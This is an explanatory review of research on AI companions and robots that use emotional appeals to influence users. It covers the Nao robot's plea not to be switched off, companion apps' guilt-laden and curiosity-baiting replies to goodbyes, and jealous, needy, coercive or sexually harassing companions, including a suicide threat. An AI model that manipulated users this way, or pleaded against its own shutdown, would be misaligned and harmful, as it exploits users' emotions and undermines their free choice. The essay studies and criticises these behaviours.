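In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. Each participant worked with Nao to plan a week and answered questions about their preferences. With some participants, Nao told jokes and talked about itself, while with others it stuck to the task. The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. With half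 the participants, Nao responded, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was afraid.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. The other 30 who heard it (70%) switched the robot off, although they would have lost nothing by leaving it on. Some of those who left it on explained that they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or worried about doing something wrong.

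The friendly conversation had no significant effect on whether people switched Nao off. Among those who switched it off after it pleaded to stay on, people who had chatted with it socially took about 6 seconds, while those who had met the task-focused version took about 14. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the friendlier version to cause more hesitation. They suggest that an emotional plea was confusing from a robot that had seemed like a machine. The result counts against the simple idea that warmth makes a machine harder to refuse.

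### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that tested both machines and people.

| Task | Response to disobedience | Obeyed the machine | Obeyed the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting while coins vanish | None | 64.3% | 63.9% |
| Cooperating after a chat every round | Partner stops cooperating | 85% of rounds | About 77% of rounds |
| Giving electric shocks | Spoken pressure to continue | 90% | 90% |
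| Changing file extensions | Spoken encouragement to continue | 63% | 75% |
| Pausing a paid sorting task | Orders to stop, sometimes locked arms | 53% of rounds | 75% of rounds |

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The 12-point gap in the file task is well within the shock experiment's margin of error, so the two Polish results are compatible. The coins experiment is far more precise, and the similarity it found between the AI and the person is real, at least for that kind of rule.

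A likely reason for the remaining differences is the source of the authority. In the coins task, the rule had the study's authority, and ChatGPT's name made little difference. The university laboratory probably gave the robot in the shock experiment some authority too. In the file task, people needed repeated encouragement to go on, so they had many chances to decide that the robot's wishes didn't matter. Similarly, people searching blurry radar images for targets kept going for about 28 minutes with a human coach, but for only 10 or 11 with robots.

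Complying also required different kinds of sacrifice. A participant in the coins task gave up $1.20 in a single decision that took a few seconds. Changing files took continuous effort, and each stop in the sorting task put the bonus at risk. Several of Jois and Wagner's participants cited the bonus as their reason for disobeying. None of these experiments varied only the sacrifice, so its effect is hard to separate from that of authority.

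A human experimenter sat in full view during every session of Jois and Wagner's study, which makes the lower compliance with the robot harder to explain. If the experimenter's authority carried over to the robot, the gap in compliance should have shrunk. Perhaps it did, and would have been wider without the experimenter in the room. Participants may also have felt rude ignoring the experimenter's own order, but not ignoring the robot's in front of the experimenter.

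People are also more willing to carry out an odd request, such as throwing a book in the bin, for a robot in the room than for one on a video screen. But humans may lose this advantage too when they appear on a screen. About 45% of people completed all 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, whether a virtual character or a human on a video call gave the instructions. Most companions exist only on a screen, and many of the friends they compete with for attention are also present only on a screen.

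People also care who gains from their cooperation. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 1,198 people reciprocated more with a machine when they knew that a person would receive its earnings than when they knew that nobody would. More than 160 earlier studies had differed in who received the machine's earnings or in what they told participants about this, which probably explains some of their conflicting results. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) makes a similar point about fairness, that people can feel less obliged to return an agent's favour even when it cooperates perfectly well. A company gains from a user's cooperation with a companion, but a message about loneliness suggests that the companion itself does.

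### Testing an intimate companion

These experiments mostly tested machines acting as authorities or strangers, so they apply only indirectly to intimate companions. A lover's complaint is very different from a rule printed in the instructions, and ten minutes with a robot is too short to form a relationship. Experiments on how users say goodbye to companion apps are more relevant because they test the kind of appeal that companions make.

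In the coins experiment, Suri and colleagues asked participants how close they felt to the rule setter, on a scale from 1 to 11. Ratings averaged 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for a fellow Prolific user. When participants imagined that more than four-fifths of other people disapproved of breaking ChatGPT's rule, 82% of those who felt closer to it would comply, compared with 66% of those who felt more distant. In the coins task itself, the gap was only five percentage points and could have been due to chance.

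Feeling close to ChatGPT may not have caused the extra compliance. Some participants may have been more agreeable about everything. The people who felt closer also believed more strongly in following rules generally, and they complied more even when hardly anyone disapproved. People who felt closer to a human rule setter showed the same pattern.

Other evidence suggests that a companion could influence people more than a robot boss could. A small humanoid robot was better at getting people to change their answers on attention and memory tasks when it acted as a peer than when it controlled their rewards and penalties. Reinecke and colleagues' survey similarly found a dislike of AI authority. Results about robot supervisors may therefore underestimate how much a companion could influence people by sounding hurt.

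An experiment would have to assign people to companions at random, because people who choose to have one differ from people who don't. New users could spend eight weeks with one of two chatbots running on the same model. One would be a companion that remembered the user's life and talked about itself, and the other would be an assistant that discussed the same topics but did neither. A third group could exchange messages with a human stranger for the same period, to show whether users give less weight to a companion's expressions of hurt than to a person's.

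In the first and last weeks, everyone would play several rounds of the coins task, with their own chatbot asking them to wait for the sign. Half of each group would get a mildly hurt message whenever they broke the rule, and the other half a neutral acknowledgement. The outcome would be how often they complied in the later rounds. The effect of closeness on the reproach is then

(*C*<sub>hurt</sub> − *C*<sub>neutral</sub>) for the companion − (*C*<sub>hurt</sub> − *C*<sub>neutral</sub>) for the assistant,

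where *C* is the rate of compliance. For example, if hurt messages raised compliance from 60% to 75% with the companion but only from 60% to 65% with the assistant, closeness would have added ten points.

Such an experiment would need roughly 750 people in each of the four chatbot groups, or 3,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect with one yes-or-no decision per person. Several rounds per person would reduce that number somewhat. Because the researchers would be trying to make people who are attached to a chatbot feel guilty, they would also have to keep the reproaches mild and exclude anyone in crisis, even though people in crisis may be the most easily influenced.

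Testing in both the first and last weeks would also show how the effect of the hurt messages changes over time. If users comply out of automatic politeness, the messages should become less effective with both chatbots. If closeness matters, they should become more effective, but only with the companion.

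## Guilt and politeness when users say goodbye

Users can leave a chatbot by closing the window, but some say goodbye first, which gives the app a chance to respond before they go. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp studied how companion apps respond to these goodbyes and what users then do. Their 2025 study is the most direct measurement so far of a companion app exploiting a social norm, although the largest effect it found came from curiosity rather than politeness.

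### Why goodbyes are awkward

When people say goodbye, one person announces that they are leaving and the other accepts. It is rude to leave before the other person has answered, and if they ask a question or look hurt, courtesy calls for a reply and the goodbye has to start again. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas describes farewells as "emotionally sensitive events", in which the wish to leave conflicts with norms of politeness. A friend who prolongs a goodbye will eventually get tired, but a companion AI can respond to every goodbye with something that seems to need an answer.

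In the data the researchers examined, about 11% to 20% of users explicitly said goodbye before leaving. The share rose steeply after longer conversations, to over half on some apps. Users who give a companion the chance to respond before they leave have therefore often just spent a long time with it.

### How six apps replied

The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps. Five were popular companion apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai), and the sixth, Flourish, was designed for mental health and wellbeing. A GPT model played the user, although the researchers call these "real farewells". The model exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, then sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now." Each conversation started with a new account or a fresh chat, so the companion had no history with the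 user.

Two of the authors read the replies and agreed on nearly all of them. They found six tactics, listed here with each one's share of the manipulative replies. The shares total more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

- Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon (34.2%)
- Implying that the user's departure hurts the companion (21.1%)
- Pressing the user with questions (19.8%)
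- Holding out something the user would miss, such as a selfie (15.5%)
- Describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm (13.4%)
- Carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye (3.2%)

A companion that responds to a goodbye with "You're leaving already?" is mildly reproaching the user for bad manners, and one that says it will suffer alone is reproaching the user for unkindness. Both responses are sanctions for breaking a social norm. A pressing question relies on the norm that people should answer questions. Offering a selfie expresses no disapproval, so it isn't norm enforcement, even if it keeps the user just as long.

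The apps differed a lot. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish used none. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the five companion apps. Including Flourish, the figure is 31.2%, or 374 of 1,200 replies. Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* gave 43%, which matches neither figure. These averages give each app equal weight, however many people use it, so they don't show how often a typical user encounters the tactics.

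Flourish shows that software can hold an emotional conversation and still let users leave. De Freitas and his colleagues take it as evidence that an app's purpose affects how it behaves, but one app can't establish that.

About 79 of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps appealed to the companion's own hurt. If 15% of chats end with an explicit goodbye, a user would get such an appeal in roughly one chat in a hundred, or about four times a year with daily use. This rough estimate is for users who have just started talking to a companion, and the audit can't show whether the appeals become more common after months of conversation.

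### An experiment with a chatbot called Jessie

To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers paid 1,161 US adults $3 each to chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. Participants then saw a pop-up message that the required time was over, with a request to send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie replied in one of six ways, chosen at random. Participants could end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. They received a small bonus for the extra time but didn't know in advance that they would.

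The table shows the average amount of further chatting after each reply.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds | Messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye (control) | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
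| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the friendly goodbye did, and the differences were statistically significant. The experiment did not test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye, so the Harvard Gazette's statement that all six categories worked goes further than the evidence.

The best-known claim about the study is that these tactics increase engagement by up to 14 times. That figure applies only to the number of messages people sent after a reply promising "one more thing". They sent an average of 3.60 messages, compared with 0.23 in the control group. That is about 15.7 times as many, or 14.7 times more, which the researchers report as 14. People who got that reply also stayed about six times as long and wrote seven times as many words. The ratio for messages is so high partly because the control group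 sent almost none. The promise added about 3.4 messages and 82 seconds per person.

The needy reply had the smallest effect on all three measures, though the effect of "You're leaving already?" was almost as small. The needy reply quadrupled the number of messages but added only 0.7 messages and 26 seconds per person. At $12 an hour, roughly what the study paid, 26 seconds is worth about nine cents. By comparison, most participants in the coins task gave up $1.20 to follow an arbitrary rule.

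Part of the effect may have nothing to do with emotion. The friendly goodbye closed the conversation, while the other five replies left it open. A neutral question, such as one about the user's plans for the evening, might also have produced an extra message or two. The experiment didn't include such a reply, so it can't show how much of the effect came from emotional appeals and how much came from leaving the conversation open.

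The participants' wish to leave was also partly artificial, because a pop-up told them to say goodbye and some may have been happy to keep chatting. In everyday use, people who say goodbye usually have a reason to leave, such as a bus to catch, and that could make them harder to keep in the conversation.

### Many polite replies, but no sign of guilt

The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations, 50 for each manipulative reply. Of these participants, 42.8% answered politely, 30.5% carried on out of curiosity and 14.8% reacted negatively. These categories could overlap. Most (75.4%) said again that they wanted to leave.

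Politeness was most common after the two replies that reproached the user most plainly. It appeared in 55.3% of the continued chats after "You're leaving already?" and in 54.2% after the needy plea, compared with 22.4% after the promise of one more thing. All the participants knew that Jessie was an AI. Even so, one reassured a pleading Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Another, whose arm Jessie had supposedly grabbed, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

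Participants generally answered Jessie's appeals, following the norm that one doesn't walk out on somebody who is speaking, but most then repeated that they were going. Answering out of courtesy is a much weaker form of compliance than agreeing to stay. An app designed to prolong conversations could still use this courtesy, because each polite answer gives the companion another turn.

These percentages cover only people who kept writing, so they overstate how common politeness was among everyone who saw the replies. If, hypothetically, 40% of those who got the needy plea wrote back, the 54.2% of them who answered politely would be only about 22% of everyone who got it. The researchers also didn't code any control conversations. People who answer a friendly goodbye probably write something like "you too", which is also polite, so the coding can't show that the manipulative replies made anyone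 more polite.

After the chat, participants rated how much anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular emotion. It multiplies two numbers:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*,

where *a* is how far the reply raised the emotion above its level in the control group, and *b* is how much extra chatting went with each additional point of that emotion. If a reply doesn't raise guilt, or if guiltier people don't chat more, the indirect effect through guilt is zero.

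Neither guilt nor enjoyment helped explain the extra engagement after any of the replies. Anger helped explain how many messages and words people sent after each of the five manipulative replies, but not how long they stayed. Many of those messages were probably quick protests. One participant answered the needy plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Engagement in this experiment therefore includes both defiance and compliance, and a company that counted only messages would treat both as success.

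De Freitas and his colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter, since it usually arises in close relationships and participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit feeling guilty towards a chatbot. A bigger problem is that the questionnaire didn't ask about politeness or obligation. People can be polite out of habit without feeling guilty, as the students in Nass's experiment presumably were when they flattered a desktop computer. The lack of reported guilt is therefore compatible with automatic politeness, but it does count against the idea that strangers stay because they fear hurting the companion.

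Guilt can affect how people respond to a chatbot they barely know. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared ways for a chatbot to give advice about behaviour, including a polite style and one in which it seemed to let slip what it wanted the user to do. The polite style caused less guilt and anger but was also less engaging. Some participants said the other style made them feel guilty and reconsider their plans. But they were reacting to advice about their own habits, which may give people a better reason for guilt than a chatbot's claim to be lonely.

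### Curiosity after five minutes

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether a longer chat makes a manipulative farewell more effective. Participants talked to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes and then got either a friendly goodbye or the promise of one more thing. The promise worked again, equally well after both lengths of chat.

De Freitas told Harvard Gazette that "these emotional manipulation tactics work" even after five minutes. The experiment supports this for the promise of something interesting, the only tactic it tested, but provides no evidence about how quickly guilt develops. Such a promise doesn't require a relationship, whereas "I need you" may become more persuasive once the user has reason to believe it. Adding ten minutes to the conversation would be a poor test of that.

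The results also suggest that curiosity explains less than the study's summary implies. After the 15-minute chats, the promise raised average curiosity from 52.5 to 67.7 points out of 100. Each additional point went with about 0.4 seconds more of chatting, so the indirect effect was

15.2 × 0.41 ≈ 6 seconds.

The same promise added 82 seconds in the Jessie experiment. If its total effect was similar this time, measured curiosity accounted for less than a tenth of the added time and about the same proportion of the added messages. Curiosity ratings were closely correlated with enjoyment ratings (*r* = 0.74), so the two are hard to separate.

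Curiosity clearly played some part, since every coded chat that continued after the promise showed signs of it, often in replies like "Sure what is it?" But a one-off rating may measure curiosity poorly. People may also have stayed because asking what the one more thing was got them an answer, which invited another reply. Manners could have contributed too, since it is rude to leave just after someone says they have something to add. Even so, the most effective reply in the experiment contained no reproach, so norm enforcement can't explain most of the 14-fold increase.

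### The cost to the company

Pleading with users can also put them off. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional app, Companiona, that ended with either a neutral goodbye or one of the five manipulative replies. They then rated how likely they were to stop using such an app and to warn others about it, each on a 100-point scale.

After the needy plea, the average intention to quit was 70.0, compared with 45.6 after a neutral goodbye. The average intention to speak badly of the app was 62.1, compared with 35.5. Only the grabbed arm produced higher ratings. The needy plea also made people more inclined to think that the company deserved to be sued, although the average was still low (31.0, compared with 16.6). The promise of one more thing made no significant difference to any of these ratings.

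Guilt is a poor choice for a company that cares only about engagement and reputation, because the needy plea gained the least time and carried nearly the highest penalty. The promise of something to miss gained the most time and carried hardly any penalty. Yet appeals to the companion's hurt were more common in the audit than these promises. Perhaps nobody designed the appeals, and models trained on human writing produce a clingy partner's reactions without being instructed to. Companies may also have noticed the extra messages but not the people who later left. The researchers couldn't tell whether the companions' messages came from developers' instructions or from the models' training.

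In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), a podcast report, De Freitas says that people are bad at detecting manipulation that works through fear of missing out. The ratings support a weaker version of this. Participants judged all five replies, including the promise, more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, so they seem to have noticed something but not minded much. A later summary of the research, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people chatting when they perceive an intention to manipulate them.

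Participants in the Companiona experiment judged a few lines from a stranger's chat, and what people say about quitting an imaginary app is weak evidence of what they would do with a companion they liked. The same plea might seem creepy from Jessie but touching from a partner of two years. But some people also objected without being asked. One person who had talked to Jessie posted a screenshot on Reddit, where another participant described their own chatbot as "suddenly possessive and clingy". Someone else was reminded of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left.

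### Later audits and closer relationships

Later audits have found similar replies on other apps. In November 2025, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues told companions on Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi that the user was going to unsubscribe and delete the app (*Playing Games with My Heart*, 2026). Most of the companions expressed sadness or asked the user to justify the decision. Linky's companion asked, "Why would you do that?" Nomi's begged the user not to go and said it valued their friendship and would miss them deeply.

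This test used one message per app and had no control, so it can't provide rates to compare with the earlier audit. Replika was the only app in both. Deleting an app also differs from logging off for the night, because a friend would naturally ask why someone was leaving for good. The replies do show that the behaviour isn't confined to the apps De Freitas and his colleagues chose. Rauh and colleagues also found that some apps expressed worry when the user had been away, which could make a user feel guilty at the start of a conversation as well as the end.

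Researchers now look for such behaviour in general-purpose chatbots too. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes 37 deceptive patterns compiled by the Center for Democracy & Technology, which studied ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as Replika and Character.AI. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of automated tests, checks whether an assistant uses unrequested tactics to prolong a conversation or bring the user back. It lists guilt language, such as "I thought you forgot about me", separately from cliffhangers, which is useful because the farewell experiments suggest that guilt and curiosity work differently. A single score for manipulative goodbyes could fall because an app had stopped using guilt language, even if it had started using more cliffhangers.

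None of these audits measured what users did next. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) provides some evidence from real relationships, using the chat histories of people who were often very heavy users. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people absorbed in a long conversation may be more likely to turn romantic. The romantic messages also weren't necessarily replies to a goodbye. But participants in Chen and Hiniker's study did describe companions coaxing them into talking longer.

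In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas later proposed an explanation that gives guilt a larger role. He distinguishes the motive to seek comfort from the motive to give it. A companion that seems distressed when the user leaves appeals to both, since the user would be giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need help. He cites the farewell experiments in support, but they showed only that the tactics prolong conversations. They found no effect through guilt, one of the feelings his account relies on.

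Researchers could settle the matter by strengthening people's attachment to a companion, for example through repeated conversations and personal disclosures. If the account is right, the companion's displays of distress should then keep them in the conversation longer. The needy plea, which had the smallest effect on people who had just met Jessie, should have a much larger effect on people who have spent months with a companion.

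## Jealousy, neediness and other demands in longer relationships

Over weeks or months, some companions object to the user's other relationships, repeatedly ask for reassurance, complain about absences and press for sex. The evidence comes from interviews, screenshots and app reviews. It shows what these demands look like and how some users respond, but without a control group it can't show how much the demands changed anyone's behaviour.

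Chen and Hiniker give the most detailed account. They interviewed sixteen participants for about an hour each, then invited them to share screenshots of particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation, and thirteen did. All the participants had started their relationships between the ages of 18 and 25. The relationships had lasted from one month to two years, and ten were ongoing.

Chen and Hiniker divide the companions' behaviour into three groups. "Manufacturing intimacy" means making the relationship feel closer and more serious, for example by proposing marriage or insisting that the companion really exists. "Fostering co-dependency" means asking the user for care, promising to always be there, and repeatedly ending messages with questions. "Violating relational boundaries" covers possessiveness, unwanted sexual advances and picking fights. Most demands on users fall into the last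 two groups, but manufactured intimacy makes them more believable. For example, jealousy seems less absurd from a companion that has called the user "the most important person in my life".

Jealous or needy behavior in companion AI has been called a "relationship-based deceptive pattern", a design that exploits the human impulse to build and look after relationships so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own. The term also covers older designs, such as a button that makes people feel bad for declining an offer. However, interviews with users can't establish whether a company intended its companion to be jealous, or whether the jealousy made any money.

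### Exclusivity

The woman who started calling her boyfriend "my boy best friend" still got jealous messages from her companion. When she later visited his city, the companion sent her notifications, including "Hey, where are you?" and "Oh, why are you with a person and not me right now?" It also told her, "I could be better." Notifications can deliver these complaints before a user opens the app, so changing the subject in the chat no longer avoids them.

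Another participant, a 20-year-old woman, used the Chinese app Maoxiang. In one role-play, she was a student and her companion was the professor. While she tried to follow the lecture, he fixated on a male student sitting next to her. He accused her of being unfaithful, and she had to explain herself repeatedly, which she found "completely unreasonable". The companion stretched the norm of fidelity to forbid sitting next to a fictional classmate.

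Knox and colleagues call this trait "high attachment anxiety", a psychological term for a persistent fear of losing a partner. They cite a Reddit thread about possessive Replikas, in which one user's companion had said several times that he preferred the user not to date anyone else. Jealousy can also appear in short interactions and in products that aren't sold as companions. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose, in a single conversation, that he and his wife didn't love each other and that he was in love with the chatbot.

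Knox and colleagues suggest that users may see less of other people to avoid jealous reactions from the AI, and that young users may learn to regard such reactions as normal. They present these effects as hypotheses for others to test. The two women described smaller problems. One hid a relationship from a chatbot, and the other spent a lesson defending herself.

Users also expect companions to be faithful. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected screenshots of Replika conversations and found 314 in which the companion showed or implied an attachment to someone else. One user wrote, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it". Another, in Laestadius and colleagues' study, felt cheated on and stopped using the app for a while. Partners commonly punish each other by withdrawing affection, but here only the user was hurt, because he missed his "virtual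 girlfriend" and felt lonely.

Companions don't always compete with other people. When a 21-year-old woman told her Replika that she would like to go out and talk to people, it agreed that she should, then added, "But until then, you always have me." Knox and colleagues suggest a reply that does less to draw the user back, in which the companion tells the user to enjoy their time with friends and says it will be there afterwards.

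### Care

The Maoxiang companion also asked for reassurance. The woman told it every morning that she loved it, but it kept asking whether she was sincere or was only there because it met some need of hers. "I kept swearing," she said, "but he just wouldn't believe me." The companion relied on the norm that a loving partner comforts an insecure one, and it expressed disbelief as the sanction. It accepted no answer as enough, so she could never fully comply.

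She suspected that the platform used some of his messages to get her to chat. But she also reasoned that a companion's sense of time might depend almost entirely on conversations with its user, so being ignored could frighten it, and she still sympathized with the character.

A 24-year-old man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that hearing this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when he was busy or his life got better. He immediately asked what was worrying it, so within two messages the conversation had moved from his tiredness to the companion's fears. The reply also treated an improvement in his life as a possible betrayal, which is unhelpful to suggest to someone who is struggling.

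Some of the Replika users studied by Laestadius and colleagues faced much heavier demands. Their companions claimed to have depression or anxiety, and one said that it was empty inside and didn't understand the point of living. Its user did everything they could to "let her know she is loved". Others called their Replikas "clingy" or "toxic", or compared them to an abusive partner. But users could also enjoy being needed because it made them feel valued, so the same message may comfort someone at one time and burden them at another.

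Requests for care can cost money too. In an exchange that Zhang and colleagues paraphrase, a user had bought their Replika a new outfit but didn't have enough of the app's coins for a necklace. The Replika asked for the necklace anyway, and the user promised to try to make it work.

Knox and colleagues describe a related trait, the tendency to make people protective. Their most striking example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who sought legal representation for the company's LaMDA chatbot after it reportedly expressed a fear of being turned off. Google fired him for revealing confidential information. Lemoine believed the chatbot might be a person, so his case is weak evidence about users who are sure it isn't, but it shows how much someone may give up once they take a chatbot's fear seriously.

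### Constancy

The milder complaints about absence are hard to distinguish from affection. The woman whose Replika had encouraged her to meet people decided to delete the app after an exam, because she no longer needed the support. The farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in again several years later for Chen and Hiniker's study, the companion greeted her with "I've missed you", falsely implying that somebody had been waiting for her.

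The most serious threat in the study came from a character on Character.AI. The participant, a 21-year-old woman, didn't know that another user had based it on a character with a mental illness from a book. At first the character seemed like a gentleman, and at one point he more or less proposed to her. Later he told her that she looked like an idiot and objected to the dress she planned to wear to a party. When she wanted to break up, he said, "Please don't leave me... If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself."

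The threat appeals to the duty to prevent a death, which is much stronger than any duty to be polite or faithful. She knew he wasn't a real person, but the threat still "scared [her] a lot", partly because suicide is a distressing subject whoever brings it up. The relationship ended, and she told the interviewers she was afraid to try another with an AI.

This is the study's clearest case of coercion, but it doesn't fit the definition of a relationship-based deceptive pattern well, because the definition requires the design to serve the product and this threat frightened a customer away. The model may have been playing a disturbed character too faithfully. A threat can harm a user without helping the company, and this one might have kept a more dependent user from leaving.

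Laestadius and colleagues found similar messages in older posts. One Replika said it wanted to kill itself, and another narrated cutting its wrist. The researchers point out that software can't carry out such a threat, and that a casual user would probably stop using the app. They regard staying in a distressing relationship, when nothing really prevents leaving, as a sign of emotional dependence.

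Human relationships often end without anyone deciding to end them, because people move away or their lives change. Knox and colleagues note that an AI companion can last indefinitely, which leaves the user to end the relationship. One Replika user wrote on Reddit that they had been "negligent" in creating something whose existence relied on their attention, and asked how it could go on without them. Some Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, offer a gentler model for ending the relationship, because they grew up, found a partner and left home.

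Knox and colleagues also discuss a Florida teenager who became isolated as his relationship with a possessive Character.AI companion intensified. He killed himself shortly after it asked him to "come home" to it. They say isolation and dependency appear to have contributed to his death, but we can't tell from the order of events how much the companion's messages mattered compared with everything else in his life.

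### Sexual and emotional availability

The Maoxiang companion who justified sexual conversations by the stage the relationship had reached also said that sexuality was part of his nature, and he wouldn't answer the woman's questions until he had indulged a fantasy. The woman on Character.AI was typing about having dinner together when her companion said, "I cannot control myself. You look delicious". When she told him to stop, he apologised several times and then started again. Between people, an apology usually ends an argument because it implies that the behaviour will change. If it doesn't change, the person who accepted the apology has to have the argument again.

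*AI-induced sexual harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) analysed 800 complaints about Replika from Google Play Store reviews. In 177 of them (22.1%), the chatbot persisted with sexual behaviour, often after the user had objected. In 85 (10.6%), a safety measure had failed. One reviewer had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent advances and received them anyway. Another 93 (11.6%) described a romantic or sexual approach followed by an offer of a paid subscription.

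Most of this is harassment rather than norm enforcement. A chatbot that ignores "no" pressures the user without appealing to any rule the user has broken. A companion enforces a norm when it says that a partner at this stage ought to agree. One advertisement in the reviews came closer to using a norm. In the seventh message of a first conversation, a Replika offered blurred lingerie pictures because, it said, it had "missed" the user.

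A companion's sulking can also cost the user money. A 23-year-old woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had an AI boyfriend on the app BIMOBIMO who angrily blocked her when they argued, and she had to win him back. The norm is that couples make up after a quarrel, and the sanction is the silent treatment. Arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, so she often had to pay to continue. The platform gained from the quarrels, but this doesn't show that anyone designed the companion to start them.

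Companions also insult people. Zhang and colleagues found 658 screenshots containing verbal abuse, such as "You're a failure". In one role-play, a user marked a reply with a thumbs-down and Replika swore at them. That button is meant for correcting the companion, so the insult punishes the user for doing so.

### How common the demands are

The largest collection of such cases is Zhang and colleagues' set of 35,390 conversation excerpts, which 10,149 users posted to Replika's main Reddit forum between 2017 and 2023. Researchers read 2,000 of them, and GPT-4o classified the rest. They judged 29.3% of the excerpts harmful and sorted the harm into six categories. The two largest were harassment and violence (34.3% of harmful cases) and "relational transgression" (25.9%), which means breaking a relationship's stated or unstated rules. The others were misinformation, verbal abuse and hate, substance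 abuse and self-harm, and privacy violations.

Zhang and colleagues report each behaviour as a share of the harmful cases. The table also gives each behaviour's share of all excerpts, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Behaviour | Share of harmful cases | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| Disregard for the user's feelings | 13.2% | 3.8% |
| Verbal abuse | 6.4% | 1.9% |
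| Control | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Manipulation | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Infidelity | 3.0% | 0.9% |

Control and manipulation are the categories closest to this section's subject, and together they make up less than 3% of the excerpts. Jealousy has no category of its own, and some of the examples are mild. One user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me!!" The researchers count this as control, but plenty of people would take it as a joke.

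GPT-4o also seems to have labelled excerpts harmful more readily than the researchers did. The researchers found harm in 454 (22.7%) of a random sample of 2,000 excerpts, while the totals imply that GPT-4o labelled nearly 30% of the rest harmful. That gap is too large to be due to chance. However, when the researchers checked a sample of the excerpts GPT-4o had labelled harmful, they mostly agreed with the labels.

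A bigger problem is that users chose which screenshots to post. Suppose that a share *r* of all conversations contains a jealous message, and that users are *w* times as likely to post those conversations as others. The share of jealous conversations among the posts is then

*rw* ÷ (*rw* + 1 − *r*).

If 1% of conversations involved jealousy and people were 20 times as likely to post those as other conversations (both figures are invented), jealousy would appear in about 17% of the posts. The bias could also go the other way if people were embarrassed to share such conversations. Nobody can calculate the true rate from the posts without knowing *w*, how much more or less likely people are to post conversations involving jealousy.

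Interviews have the same problem, with far fewer people. Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached people who had already written about their relationships online. One of their sixteen participants described a suicide threat. Even if the sixteen had been a random sample of young people with AI partners, the true share who had experienced such a threat could be from about 0.2% to 30%. The study shows that such threats happen, and that possessive or needy behaviour occurs on several unrelated products, including ChatGPT.

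App reviews suggest that sexual harassment was a minority complaint. Namvarpour and colleagues' 800 cases are about 0.5% of the 154,315 reviews they started with, and such complaints never exceeded 3% of a month's reviews. The true number of complaints is probably higher, because the researchers left out very short and long reviews, and the software that searched the rest may have missed some. In a study of Reddit posts, *Technically Love* (2026) found 181 about unwanted intimate behaviour and 200 about intimate relationships with a companion. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), which studied a Reddit community of people with AI partners, found that 2.3% of posts expressed concern about emotional manipulation by companies.

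Replika showed very little open disapproval in a controlled test. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had a language model play nine vulnerable users, each with a Replika boyfriend or girlfriend. After 40 exchanges to get acquainted, each simulated user discussed risky topics, including infidelity, for up to 15 turns per topic. Software identified curiosity as the main emotion in 39.8% of Replika's 1,674 replies and caring in 20.7%. Anger and annoyance were each the main emotion in less than 1%, and disapproval and disappointment were also rare.

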